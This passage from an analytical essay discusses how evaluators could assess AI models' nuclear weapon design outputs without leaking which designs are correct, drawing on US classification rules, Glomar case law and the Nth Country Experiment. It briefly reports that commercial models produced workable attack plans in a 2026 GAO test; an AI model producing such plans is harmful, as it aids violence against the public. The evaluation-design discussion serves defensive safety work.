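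Part 1045 may prevent officials from avoiding this by classifying every design, right or wrong. It forbids them to classify information that needs no protection for national security or nonproliferation reasons, and a critic would argue that a worthless design needs none. The government could reply that releasing the worthless designs would identify the good ones by elimination, so the whole set needs protection. This seems a sound security argument, but the regulation does not mention it, and it would stretch a test that officials apply to the specific information under review.

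The spread of capable models may also weaken the case for classifying a correct design. The Director has to consider whether information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. If several commercial models could produce the same design on request, a developer could argue that this condition was nearly met. The government could answer that users cannot tell the right design from the seven wrong ones beside it, so which design is correct would still be secret.

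### Marks before a decision

Until someone decides whether an output contains Restricted Data, the regulation requires its holder to protect it at the highest level and category it might have. The holder must date it, mark that level and category at the top and bottom of every page, and write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front cover. If a classifier finds no guidance and refers the matter to the Director, the output must be protected at least as Secret Restricted Data until the Director answers.

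This provisional mark suits an evaluator because it records a possibility. People don't need formal classification authority to apply it, so a company's own staff could mark every output on a sensitive subject without consulting anyone who knows the secret. If the person marking can't tell right designs from wrong ones, and no better-informed person influences where the mark goes, it is equally likely to appear on either, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.

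The same procedure could work inside a government's classified computer system. Under Part 1045, output from such a system that bears a Restricted Data mark needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper. An agency testing a model there could put the same provisional mark on every answer as it appears, so nobody would have to react to any particular one.

Provisional marks are temporary. A derivative classifier must review a working paper when it leaves the group preparing it, when someone files it permanently, or 180 days after it was created or last changed. Sending the paper out for classification review does not seem to trigger this requirement, because the regulation counts that review as part of preparing the document. But a model's log never changes after the day it was written, so its 180 days will run out, and the review may then give the informative answer that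 the provisional mark had postponed.

Most developers would also struggle to comply. Protecting a file as potential Secret Restricted Data means keeping it from people without clearance, including, in an ordinary company, the engineer who typed the question. Part 1045 has no special procedure for a holder with no cleared staff and no secure storage. The practical solution is to arrange custody with the government before the first test, because the output may need protection within seconds of appearing.

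### Secrets made of public facts

An output can be classified even if no single sentence in it is. The regulation describes two ways this happens. Under classification by association, two or more unclassified facts form a classified statement when combined in a particular way. Under classification by compilation, a large number of unclassified items become sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. Association might apply to a sentence that links two textbook facts, and compilation to a forty-page survey of such facts.

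Both rules resemble the government's argument in the *Progressive* case. They also matter to an evaluator because classifying a combination of facts can confirm it. Suppose a model's answer contains thirty harmless facts and a reviewer classifies it by association. The developer already knew that every fact was true, but now also knows that some of them belong together.

If the reviewer marks the paragraphs separately, the developer learns which ones led to the classification. Each part of an associated statement must carry the classification level of the whole, so two marked paragraphs among thirty unmarked ones identify the pair. Part 1045 forbids paragraph marks on anything classified by compilation, so the developer learns less from a compilation decision about which parts are dangerous, but still learns that the selection has value.

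A derivative classifier can classify by association, but to classify a compilation she needs an entry in a classification guide that covers it. Without one, the Director of Classification makes the decision for Restricted Data. An AI assessment is likely to produce compilations that no guide covers, including its own results. Three hundred unclassified answers, sorted by how far the model got with each problem, could be more sensitive than any single answer. The regulation encourages authors to put the secret part of a document in a classified addendum, but that works badly when the secret is in how the information is arranged.

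### Information that a company generated itself

The Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy can't delegate their power to classify privately generated information, which gives private authors some protection against overzealous officials. The rule was easier to apply when those authors were students and journalists who wrote one paper each, since no Secretary is going to read several hundred designs from a model.

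The regulation leaves it unclear whether the Secretary has to rule on a rederived secret. Suppose a model works out a fact that a classification guide already lists as Secret. On one reading, the fact is already Restricted Data, and a derivative classifier can mark any document that contains it. The regulation supports this reading because it distinguishes information from the medium that holds it, so a fact is the same information in a government report and in a chat log. On the other reading, the company generated the information privately, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has to decide, because the regulation makes no exception for facts the government already knew.

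The two readings affect secrecy differently. If a derivative classifier can use an existing guide to mark the output, the decision isn't announced publicly, but a developer that learns of it can infer that its model matched something on the government's list. If the Secretary decides, the developer can infer less about the list, but the department must publish a notice in the Federal Register.

The notice must protect national security and the interests of the private party, so it might not name a company, subject or level. But it would still have a date. If a company had announced a nuclear assessment of its new model two months earlier, and only one competitor had done the same, most readers would suspect one of those two companies.

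A notice could also change what outsiders believe about the technology. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model has produced a correct design. She expects a notice in half the cases where it has and in 5% of the cases where it hasn't. If a notice appears and she can connect it to that model, her estimate rises to about 53%. If none appears, it falls only to about 6%, because she was never confident that one would appear. The regulation requires a notice only after a decision to classify and sets no deadline for that decision, so the absence of a notice could mean that the output was harmless or that the Secretary had not yet decided.

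A developer may be able to avoid the notice by having the assessment done under a government contract. The regulation's example of privately generated information is work done outside such a contract, so output produced under a contract would probably go through the ordinary review. The developer would then lose the safeguard of the Secretary's signature, and the government might gain control over results the developer hoped to publish.

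## Neither confirm nor deny: giving the same answer whatever the truth

"Neither confirm nor deny" is the practice of giving the same non-answer whether the truth is yes or no. Refusing to answer protects a secret only if the person asked would also refuse when there is no secret. The non-answer is then equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the developer learns nothing from it about whether a design is right.

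Refusals usually reveal information because people save them for questions they would rather not answer. Suppose an expert identifies 80% of the wrong designs for the developer, and declines to comment on the other wrong designs and on all the right ones. A refusal is then five times as likely for a right design as for a wrong one, so it raises the developer's confidence that a design is right from 60% to 88%.

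### Three conditions for a safe refusal

A refusal to answer can reveal the secret if the secret affects when someone decides to refuse, which questions they refuse or who refuses. A refusal is therefore safe only if it is fixed in advance, covers the whole subject and binds everyone who knows the secret.

If the expert reads the design before deciding whether to comment, her decision can reflect what she read. Changing the practice midway has the same effect. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017), guidance for officials who answer information requests, gives the example of an authority that first says it doesn't hold some information and later refuses to say whether it does. The requester may conclude that the authority now has it. An evaluator who adopts a no-comment rule just after an alarming output arrives makes the same mistake, even if everyone follows the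 rule from then on.

A rule fixed in advance can still be too narrow. Suppose the expert announces in January that she will never discuss the fourth of a design's ten choices. Even if she never reveals whether option A or B is right, everyone learns that the fourth choice matters. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* tells authorities to refuse every time someone requests a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it. An evaluator can test a rule's boundary by checking whether a person without clearance could apply it. If only someone who knows the secret can tell which questions the rule covers, the rule itself reveals part of the secret.

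Even if one expert always refuses to answer, the developer can ask another. If her colleague refuses only when a design is right, his refusals give away the answer despite her consistency. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If ten people know the answer and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only about 60%.

### The Glomar Explorer

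Americans call this kind of refusal a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a commercial vessel. In the early 1970s the CIA used it to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor, and partly succeeded, according to the National Archives' *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*. When newspapers exposed the operation in March 1975, the administration took the advice of William Colby, the CIA's director, and said nothing. Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, quotes the next day's headline in the *Los Angeles Times*, "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA." The silence did not officially confirm the story, but it gave readers no reason to doubt it.

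Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then requested the CIA's records of its attempts to talk the press out of publishing. She used the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared this reply to withholding a document that says only whether the records exist.

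The D.C. Circuit reversed the lower court's ruling in the CIA's favour, though Unredacted wrongly reports that it upheld the CIA. The lower court had relied on sealed affidavits. The D.C. Circuit required the CIA to explain its refusal in public first, in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi test the explanation. It didn't decide whether the refusal was justified, and Phillippi accepted that an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether records exist.

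By then another part of the government had already disclosed details in a Los Angeles tax case, where government lawyers had filed papers describing a "covert contract" and a recovery programme under commercial cover. The D.C. Circuit remarked that the government could no longer avoid officially confirming its involvement with the ship. In May 1977 the new Carter administration gave up the refusal and acknowledged the project, according to the court's later ruling in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

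Even after all this, outsiders could be sure that an operation had taken place without knowing what came of it. Bennett (2024), a historian, describes press reports that the ship had recovered a few torpedoes and a code journal, and others that it had recovered the whole submarine. In 1981 an appeals court wondered whether the ship had "some still-secret third function". A developer can likewise know that the government examined its model's design without knowing the result.

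### What an official statement must match

An agency can lawfully refuse to confirm a fact even when it has been widely reported in the press. US courts make the agency answer only after "official acknowledgment". The D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990) sets three requirements for this: the information requested must be as specific as the information already released, it must match that information, and the earlier release must have been official and documented.

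Alan Fitzgibbon was a historian studying Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictatorship who vanished in New York in 1956. A congressional report had revealed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961. A lower court reasoned that admitting to a presence in 1956 as well would cause no further embarrassment, and ordered the CIA to disclose the location of its station. The D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that the issue was harm, not embarrassment, and that the agency's activities in a country can change over a few years, so a statement about 1960 did not match a question about 1956.

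The D.C. Circuit's *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007) applied the same test to a Glomar response. Paul Wolf, a researcher, had asked for all the CIA's records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in 1948. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, arguing that either answer would help foreign intelligence services see whom it watched or recruited. The court agreed, even though Gaitán had been dead for half a century, and said that public speculation, "no matter how widespread", could not amount to acknowledgment. But a week after the assassination, the CIA's director had read a congressional committee excerpts from agency dispatches that mentioned Gaitán. The court therefore rejected the refusal for those dispatches only, and the CIA could still try to show that their contents were exempt.

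It also matters who made the statement. In *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), a man argued that the CIA had to admit its relationship with him because the government's personnel office had already done so. The D.C. Circuit held that the other agency's disclosure did not count as official for this purpose. News reports don't count either. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), from the privacy group EPIC, contrasts two cases. The CIA could no longer refuse to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, because it had itself acknowledged having them. The National Security Agency could still refuse to confirm or deny having records on a partnership EPIC had asked about, despite widespread reports of that partnership.

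These rulings decide when a court can force an agency to answer, not whether a listener has already learned the answer. The man in *Frugone* already had confirmation from an office in a position to know, whatever the CIA said later. Likewise, if a cleared consultant informally tells a developer that its design works, the Department of Energy may keep its legal right to refuse comment, but the developer still knows that the design works. An evaluator therefore has to apply the refusal to more people than the courts would.

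### United States v. Zubaydah

In 2022, the US Supreme Court considered whether insiders can do harm by confirming what the public already believes. The CIA had held Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure, at a secret site from December 2002 to September 2003. Many people, and the European Court of Human Rights, had concluded that the site was in Poland, but the US government had never said so. Polish prosecutors were investigating, and Zubaydah asked a US court to order two former contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme to testify for the investigation. The government objected under the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

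An appeals court had allowed part of the request. According to a case summary published by the National Association of Attorneys General, the court reasoned that the location was already public and that the contractors were private parties who could not confirm anything on the government's behalf.

The Supreme Court rejected both reasons. Justice Breyer wrote that official confirmation differs in kind from speculation by the press or foreign courts, because it "leaves virtually no doubt" that the information is true. Given the contractors' part in the events, their confirmation would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself". Breyer also accepted the government's argument that foreign intelligence services that cooperate in secret expect the CIA to keep quiet even after the story gets out, and that future partners will notice if it doesn't. According to Roll Call, the CIA's director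 had told the court that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied the speculation about Poland, despite the time that had passed and the media reports.

The two contractors had testified before, using code names for the sites. Breyer thought code names would not work here, because any testimony about Zubaydah's treatment in those months would tend to confirm or deny Poland's role. The dates and purpose of the testimony would reveal the location behind the code name. An expert who calls a design "item 12" has the same problem if the developer knows which design it submitted that week.

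In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to dismiss, but only five supported the reasoning on confirmation. Justice Kagan agreed that the location deserved protection but wanted to let Zubaydah ask about his treatment separately.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, replied in dissent that there was no secret left to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) summarizes his reasons. He argued that the events were two decades old and long declassified, and that courts could use familiar tools, including code words, to keep a location out of testimony. He also said the government had not shown that the case would damage its relations with foreign services. He thought the government wanted the case dismissed to impede the Polish investigation and avoid "further embarrassment for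 past misdeeds".

Gorsuch has a good case if only the information revealed matters. If the public was already 95% sure about Poland, the contractors could remove only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The majority's better argument is about allies, who may care less about what the public believes than about whether the CIA keeps its promises.

The argument that confirmation adds information is stronger for a weapon design. A state that is 95% sure of a design and has enough material for one attempt still faces a one-in-twenty chance of wasting the material, and an expert's confirmation would remove most of that risk. So the fact that everyone already thinks a design works is a poor reason for a cleared expert to confirm it. *Zubaydah* is only an analogy, since it concerned evidence in court and the location of a prison.

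### Refusals that cover a whole class

British authorities refuse to confirm or deny whether they hold whole categories of information. The Ministry of Defence's *Guidance Note D7* (2009) says that people who request information normally have a right to know whether an authority holds it, and that "neither confirm nor deny" is an exception meant to protect information sensitive for national security. One exemption covers anything supplied by or relating to a list of security bodies. Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) describes the campaign group's requests to police bodies for information about IMSI catchers, devices that can track mobile phones. All of them refused to confirm or deny that they held the information. If forces without the devices had said so, the refusals would have identified the forces that had them.

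The British government applies the same policy to informers. In 1994 loyalist paramilitaries shot Paul Thompson dead in Belfast, and in 2024 a coroner planned to publish short summaries, or "gists", of intelligence relating to his death. The government argued that even a summary would breach the policy. A summary can reveal that intelligence exists even if it leaves out every detail. Two courts in Northern Ireland sided with the coroner, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government (*In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*, 2025). According to Belfast Media, the Supreme Court found six errors in the coroner's decision and held that the public interest "clearly lies against disclosure".

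The US Navy will neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons are aboard any particular ship. The policy works only because it also covers ships that carry none. If captains of unarmed ships could say so, an adversary could identify the armed ones by seeing which captains refused to answer. The policy has caused diplomatic problems. In 1985 New Zealand, which would not admit nuclear-armed ships to its ports, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it was carrying nuclear weapons. An exception for one friendly port would have weakened the refusal everywhere else.

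In 1991 the United States announced that it would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, but the Navy still refused to comment on individual ships. The announcement made people less likely to suspect any given ship of carrying such weapons. The refusal told them nothing more, because the Navy gave the same answer for every ship. A government could similarly publish a general assessment of what AI models can do in weapon design while refusing to discuss any single output, as long as the assessment is not based on a few outputs that readers could identify.

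### Wrongdoing, open secrets and deferential courts

Giving the same answer whatever the truth can also hide misconduct. Deb, Murray and Tan (2025), in *Legacy Issues*, argue that British governments have made blanket use of the policy to conceal what state agents did in Northern Ireland. In The Irish Times' *UK court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment* (2025), Grainne Teggart of Amnesty International calls it "policy, not law" and says the government misuses it to block the truth.

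Defenders reply that informers and their families can be in danger for decades, and that making exceptions for the worst cases would reveal which cases those were. They are right that exceptions would leak information, but that doesn't answer the charge of misuse. Outsiders cannot tell a refusal that protects an informer from one that protects a murderer's handler, and the better the refusal works, the less they can check it. The remedy has to be someone inside who sees the facts and is independent of the people refusing. In an AI assessment, that could be a cleared inspector who reads every submission and can act against an evaluator who is hiding poor work or favouring the developer.

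Refusing to confirm or deny a widely reported claim can look absurd. The usual defense is that such claims are sometimes wrong, and outsiders don't know which ones. The D.C. Circuit (1990) quoted one of its earlier opinions, which said that official acknowledgment of a widely reported fact "might well be new information". This defense is weaker when the government has already disclosed the fact itself, as it had in the Los Angeles tax case. Continuing to refuse then protects nothing and gives people a reason to doubt officials' other refusals.

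Critics also complain that judges rarely push back. Under *Wolf*, an agency's reason for refusing is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible", and judges must give substantial weight to what the agency says about classified matters. Courts defend this deference by saying that they know little about intelligence work and that a minor detail may reveal a secret when combined with information they can't see. But the agency still carries the burden of justifying a Glomar response, as the D.C. Circuit (2021) repeated, and *Phillippi* requires it to give public reasons first. In older case law on state secrets, the Supreme Court recognised that too much inquiry would expose the secret but that having none would invite abuse.

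An evaluator can explain a refusal publicly without referring to the secret. If she can't explain it in general terms to an uncleared developer, she probably based it on something in the output.

### A standing reply to a developer

An evaluator can meet all three conditions with a written reply that she settles before the developer submits anything. Modelled on the blanket answer in the Department of Energy's bulletin, the reply might read:

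> We have received your submission. We send this reply to every submission on nuclear weapon design, and we settled its wording on the date below, before we received any. We do not comment on whether material on this subject is accurate, original, important or workable. Everyone who sees your submission on our behalf has agreed to give the same answer. We ask you to protect all your material on this subject in the way our agreement describes, including material you believe to be wrong. A formal decision on classification requires a separate application.

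The date lets the developer check that no output prompted the rule. The subject is broad enough for a clerk to recognise, so nobody has to judge the physics before sending the reply. It would be best for a computer to send the reply on receipt, before anyone has read the design, because the reply then can't depend on whether the design is right.

The standing reply has to include the sentence about protection from the start. If the evaluator sends the same reply for all 100 outputs and then phones the developer to ask them to lock up number 37, the call gives away the answer the reply was meant to withhold. The sentence about classification keeps the classification procedure, which may reveal more, separate from the reply.

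Suppose the evaluator finds the standing reply too solemn for obvious nonsense, so she keeps it for alarming outputs and answers the rest with "nothing of concern here". The developer submits 100 designs, four of which are right. The evaluator sends the standing reply for those four and, to be careful, for ten of the wrong ones. The reply's wording hasn't changed, but the developer can now discard 86 designs and concentrate on the other 14, each of which has a 29% chance of being right, up from 4%.

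Giving that reply to more of the wrong designs reduces the leak only gradually. If she gave it to half of them, the developer would be left with 52 candidates, each with a nearly 8% chance of being right, and could still rule out the other 48. The leak stops only when every design gets the same reply, even the obviously wrong ones. A sceptical developer can check this by submitting a design it knows to be absurd.

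The evaluating agency also has to prepare for questions from outside. A journalist could file a freedom of information request for "all records finding that the company's design would work". If the agency replied that it had none, refusing to answer a later request would suggest that it now had some. From the first request onward, the agency would need to refuse to say whether it had records of findings about particular outputs, even when it had none. It could still admit that it had assessed the company's model. Under *Fitzgibbon*, that official admission would not force it to answer a request for the result, because the two would not match.

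## Keeping experts' reactions out of the assessment

A standing reply controls what an evaluator writes, but experts can also reveal information by frowning, hesitating, working late or asking pointed questions. The closest precedent for assessing designs that a model has rederived is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. Three physicists tried to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets while working in the same buildings as people who designed real ones, so the laboratory had to keep such reactions from them.

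### Three physicists and a hypothetical test

Officials in the early 1960s expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons and called this the Nth country problem. Livermore wanted to know how hard the design work would be for such a country. According to Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), the question was whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and limited to unclassified sources could produce a credible weapon design. The designers had to aim for a "militarily significant" explosive yield but were given no figure. They were also told to assume that any part could be manufactured, so the experiment tested only the design work.

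David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer posted to the laboratory, joined them full time in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in branches of physics far from weapons work. At his job interview, Selden tried to recall everything he knew about nuclear physics, which was little, and was puzzled that the interviewer didn't mind. He understood why only when he learned about the experiment.

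The laboratory had planned for one year. The designers submitted their full report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory's test group told the designers to assume that a test had taken place and gave them results. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) adds that the overseeing committee held a small party on 10 April with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The cake revealed the verdict as plainly as a signed report would have, but it could not influence the work because the design was already final.

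Later accounts disagree about how the experiment ended. Frank's report gives 10 April 1967 as the formal end, while the 1969 report gives September 1968, when laboratory staff discussed the work with the designers without restrictions. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained both reports, writes that Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design could work until after their last briefing to officials. According to the laboratory's own reports, which are better evidence, they received test results in April 1967, though these were simulated measurements and may not have shown clearly whether the design could work.

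### The controls

The controls protected both the laboratory's secrets and the validity of the experiment's result. A hint from an expert would have made the designers seem able to do more with public sources alone than they really could. An evaluator questioning a model needs the same care, because a prompt that nudges the model towards the right answer reveals part of the secret and inflates the model's score.

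The first control required everything about the substance of the work to be in writing. According to the operating rules, this was to stop the committee from influencing the experiment "in a casual or unrecorded manner". An expert can reread a memo before sending it, and a memo has no tone of voice. Writing also left a complete record, which the laboratory later collected in a separate report.

A. J. Hudgins was the designers' only contact, while Frank coordinated the technical documents. This arrangement kept the designers away from staff who knew about weapons. It probably also kept them from inferring anything from who answered their questions. If questions on one subject had always gone to the laboratory's most senior weapon designer, the designers could have guessed that the subject mattered.

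The designers could ask the laboratory to run calculations or search for publications, but they had to specify the problem, its limits and the result they wanted. This rule made them do their own thinking. If they had been able to ask an expert what to look at next, they would have learned what was important from the expert's choice of topic.

The committee and its specialists never volunteered information or did more than the designers asked. Dobson and colleagues compare them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way. The committee accepted that this might hinder the work, and that support staff in a real Nth country would behave differently. But if experts had corrected some mistakes, the designers could have taken their silence about everything else as approval.

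Finally, the laboratory isolated the designers from the rest of the staff to avoid "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", which a rule about memos can't prevent when an expert meets a designer in the corridor. But the isolation was incomplete, because the designers had offices inside the laboratory and two of them spent half their time there on other research.

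Some of these precautions continued after the design work ended. During 1967 and 1968 Dobson and Selden briefed government agencies and other laboratories on their work, and many of their listeners knew the secrets. Frank opened the briefings by warning that questions should not "reveal or imply classified information", because the laboratory wanted to keep the two men in an "unclassified" state. Even a question about why they had rejected a particular option could have given them classified information.

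### What leaked anyway

In an appendix to Frank's report, Dobson and Selden recorded every possible leak they could remember. They listed what they had known beforehand, the open days they had attended and the buildings they had entered. Selden also reported on Pipkorn's behalf. Officials have censored parts of the appendix, including everything about a possible leak in the published literature, so the public can't tell how serious the worst case was.

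Most of the leaks inside the laboratory were casual remarks. A colleague told Dobson he would now learn how nuclear explosives worked, and began to describe what had surprised him most about one type. Dobson cut him off and left. Another physicist mentioned what kind of instrument he was developing, which gave Dobson a new idea for making a measurement. Dobson had once asked why a certain building was so large. The answer meant nothing to him then, but it later led him to guess that the laboratory had tried something there and given up. After asking another colleague why a machine was being run in a particular way, he noted that he had learned not to ask such questions.

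Dobson observed that none of these remarks would have counted as a possible leak if they had come from an outsider known to be ignorant of weapon design. The designers looked for implications because they knew the speakers understood the subject. An ignorant person is equally likely to make a remark whether the idea is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), but a weapon designer may be much more likely to make it if the idea is right. An evaluator therefore can't judge a remark safe by reading a transcript, because its meaning depends partly on who the listener thinks is speaking.

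In the summer of 1965, the designers noticed an unusual paperweight on the desk of a colleague across the hall. They speculated about what it was, and wrote that they probably did so because they had seen it at the laboratory. They never asked, since the answer might have been secret.

The clearest leak came in the autumn of 1965, when a department secretary hurried around collecting notices for a seminar, apparently because they had gone out before anyone declassified them. The designers concluded that the subject was important to the laboratory, which confirmed an idea they were already considering. They would have learned less if staff had left the notices where they were, or if the department routinely collected all its notices after a day.

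Another leak involved no classified information and took place outside the laboratory. The description is mostly censored, but Selden wrote that he learned nothing new and that the important result was perhaps confidence that he could pass as a bomb designer. He shared this confidence with Dobson, who felt "much encouraged". People who can't test their work can continue with an approach or abandon it because of how encouraged they feel.

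Sometimes the designers protected the experiment themselves. In July 1966 Selden overheard a discussion in the next office, recognised a word that worried him and left. To prevent a repeat, he later told the colleague about the project and asked for a warning before any similar discussion. The colleague agreed, and said Selden would probably have been disqualified if he had stayed to listen.

The designers thought most of these incidents were minor, often because they already knew the information or could have found it in print. They were candid, but they wanted the experiment to be valid and may not have noticed every influence on them. Confirmation is also easy to overlook, because a person who already has an idea may feel he has learned nothing when someone inadvertently supports it. The appendix is therefore better evidence of the kinds of leak that occur than of how much they mattered.

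### What the controls cost

The designers reported that written messages were inevitably incomplete and caused some misunderstanding. Both sides spent a lot of time choosing and interpreting words. In the final year, the designers had to explain how much they understood before asking for anything, so that the specialists could reply suitably.

The designers were also reluctant to ask questions, because senior members of the laboratory answered them and early on the designers did not want to appear "more foolish than necessary". They postponed some requests and never made others. Dobson and Pipkorn joined the permanent staff in 1966, so they may have felt that future employers were reading their questions. A developer's staff could feel the same way about a government evaluator whose opinion affects whether the developer can release a model.

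The work took nearly three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned, but the controls caused only part of the delay. The designers worked part time at first, duplicated some of each other's work and repeatedly underestimated how long the rest would take. They once skipped a request to save time, but then spent longer making sure their own estimates were good enough.

Isolation may also have led the experiment to underestimate what its designers could do. Frank pointed out that they had missed the benefit of explaining and defending their work before a larger group of talented colleagues, which a real country would probably provide. But the laboratory selected its physicists strictly and gave them computer support, which could have made the task look easier than it would be elsewhere. An evaluator who isolates a model from expert feedback should say that the result describes the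 model working alone.

Requiring a written explanation can improve the design. The designers spent about half a person-year on their main report and found that clarifying their ideas for it improved their understanding. A model asked to justify every choice in detail may likewise correct some of its mistakes, so the reviewer should keep the original output and assess it separately from the explanation.

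### Secret work with a public success

From the start, the rules required the designers to protect their notebooks and anything they deduced from unclassified sources, because US law covers nuclear weapon information no matter who develops it. The designers held "Q" clearances, which normally give access to weapon design secrets. The experiment barred them from seeing any, but the clearances allowed them to keep working on what they had written themselves.

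Because the laboratory protected the notebooks from the first page, the designers could not infer from the protection whether they were right. If it had left the notebooks in an ordinary desk and provided a safe only when the work began to look credible, the designers could have inferred that they were on the right track, and any earlier copies would have been unprotected. This is another reason for a company to arrange custody before it tests a model.

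Dobson and colleagues report that the laboratory could later disclose that the experiment had taken place, that it had used only unclassified sources, and that it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. Someone joked that the briefing's classification was "Unclassified-Restricted Data", since its contents came from public sources but were secret.

Decades later, the released version of the 1967 report still omitted the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable and the entire list of public sources, as Burr (2003) notes in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. He infers that the Department of Energy did not want to make anyone more confident that they could design a weapon.

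The meaning of "succeeded" is therefore unclear. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that nothing in the released 1967 text shows that anyone except the designers expected the device to work as planned. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design wrote that confidence in its expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence that the design succeeded, though it may not have failed either. The 1969 report, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, calls the experiment successful, but that may mean only that the committee found the design credible.

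The announcement revealed little about the design because nobody outside the government had a copy. It did reveal that a small team could make progress, and such news can be valuable. Burr quotes General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, testifying in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". The Livermore designers also listed knowledge that a bomb could be built as one of their advantages over the wartime scientists.

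Livermore could describe the result publicly because it had kept the design secret from the beginning. An evaluator can't simply do the same, because the developer already has its model's output, and the statement "the model succeeded" would confirm the design in it.

### A procedure for reviewing model outputs

Livermore's rules provide part of a present-day procedure, but its reports do not mention planted test items, fixed reply dates or scripts. Those steps are inferred from the leaks Livermore recorded, with some support from forensic laboratories.

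| Step | At Livermore | Inference for model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One person handled the designers' requests | One person writes to the developer and does not know the findings |
| Messages | Written, with wording chosen each time | Written, with wording fixed before the first submission |
| Questions | Designers had to make specific requests | Reviewers ask the same follow-up questions about every item |
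| Corrections | Experts volunteered nothing | Reviewers correct neither the developer nor the model |
| Mixing | None reported | Reviewers read outputs among right, wrong and irrelevant items |
| Timing | Replies promised "in a timely fashion" | Messages leave on dates fixed in advance |
| Log | Notebooks, correspondence and a list of possible leaks | Reviewers and developer both keep records of every contact |

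The simplest way to keep experts' reactions from revealing anything is to let nobody without clearance see them. Reviewers should work in a secure room without the developer's staff. The contact should stay outside, because someone who doesn't know the findings can't reveal them by sounding worried on the phone. The other steps are needed because people outside the room can still notice some signs, such as reviewers working late, cancelling a holiday or asking for another specialist.

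#### Blind mixing

In blind mixing, a separate group adds test items to the developer's outputs, and the reviewers don't know which are which. The group needs clearances because it must prepare some correct designs, which must never leave the secure system. It also prepares plausible but wrong designs and irrelevant items, such as an essay on reactor history. If reviewers spend as much time on the irrelevant items as on the others, their working hours reveal less about what the developer submitted.

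Suppose a reviewer visibly reacts to 80% of right designs and 5% of wrong ones, and an observer can tell only whether she reacted at some point during a session. If she reads only the developer's design, a reaction has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the observer's confidence that the design is right from 60% to 96%. If she also reads nine planted designs, three right and six wrong, and reacts to each independently, she will almost certainly react to something whether or not the developer's design is right. The ratio then falls to about 1.004, and a reaction hardly changes the observer's confidence. A session with no reaction would still lower that confidence to about 24%, but such a session would happen only about three times in a thousand.

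This protection weakens if an observer knows how many of the planted designs are correct. If three are correct and the experts react to four designs, the observer has good reason to suspect that the developer's design is correct too. The separate group should therefore vary the number of correct planted designs at random and keep it secret. Mixing also can't hide a verdict that applies to every item. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review by the US Congress's watchdog, withheld which commercial model had produced which attack plan. But GAO's experts had judged both kinds of plan workable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

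Blind mixing can work in practice. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted 973 invented cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests. A quality division outside the testing sections prepared the cases, knew the expected answers and reported directly to senior management.

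The quality division first studied real cases, then copied their packaging, their paperwork and the wording of their requests. It gave each test a fictitious name, an address and an offence that suited the evidence. The group could similarly match the planted designs to the model's outputs in length, layout, style and typical errors, for example by running the model inside a classified system and having it rewrite the designs. A reviewer might still recognise a real design she had worked on, so the group should choose designs that she is unlikely to know.

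Planted items also show how often a reviewer is wrong, which an evaluator needs to know to calculate what the reviewer's verdicts would reveal. These measurements are more realistic if the reviewer doesn't know she is being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared tests. *Blind testing in firearms*, about a similar programme, also notes research finding that analysts may behave differently during declared tests.

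Another useful practice from Houston is blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the work without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions. In a weapons review, the second expert should see either every item or a random selection, because calling her in only when the first expert is alarmed would reveal that alarm.

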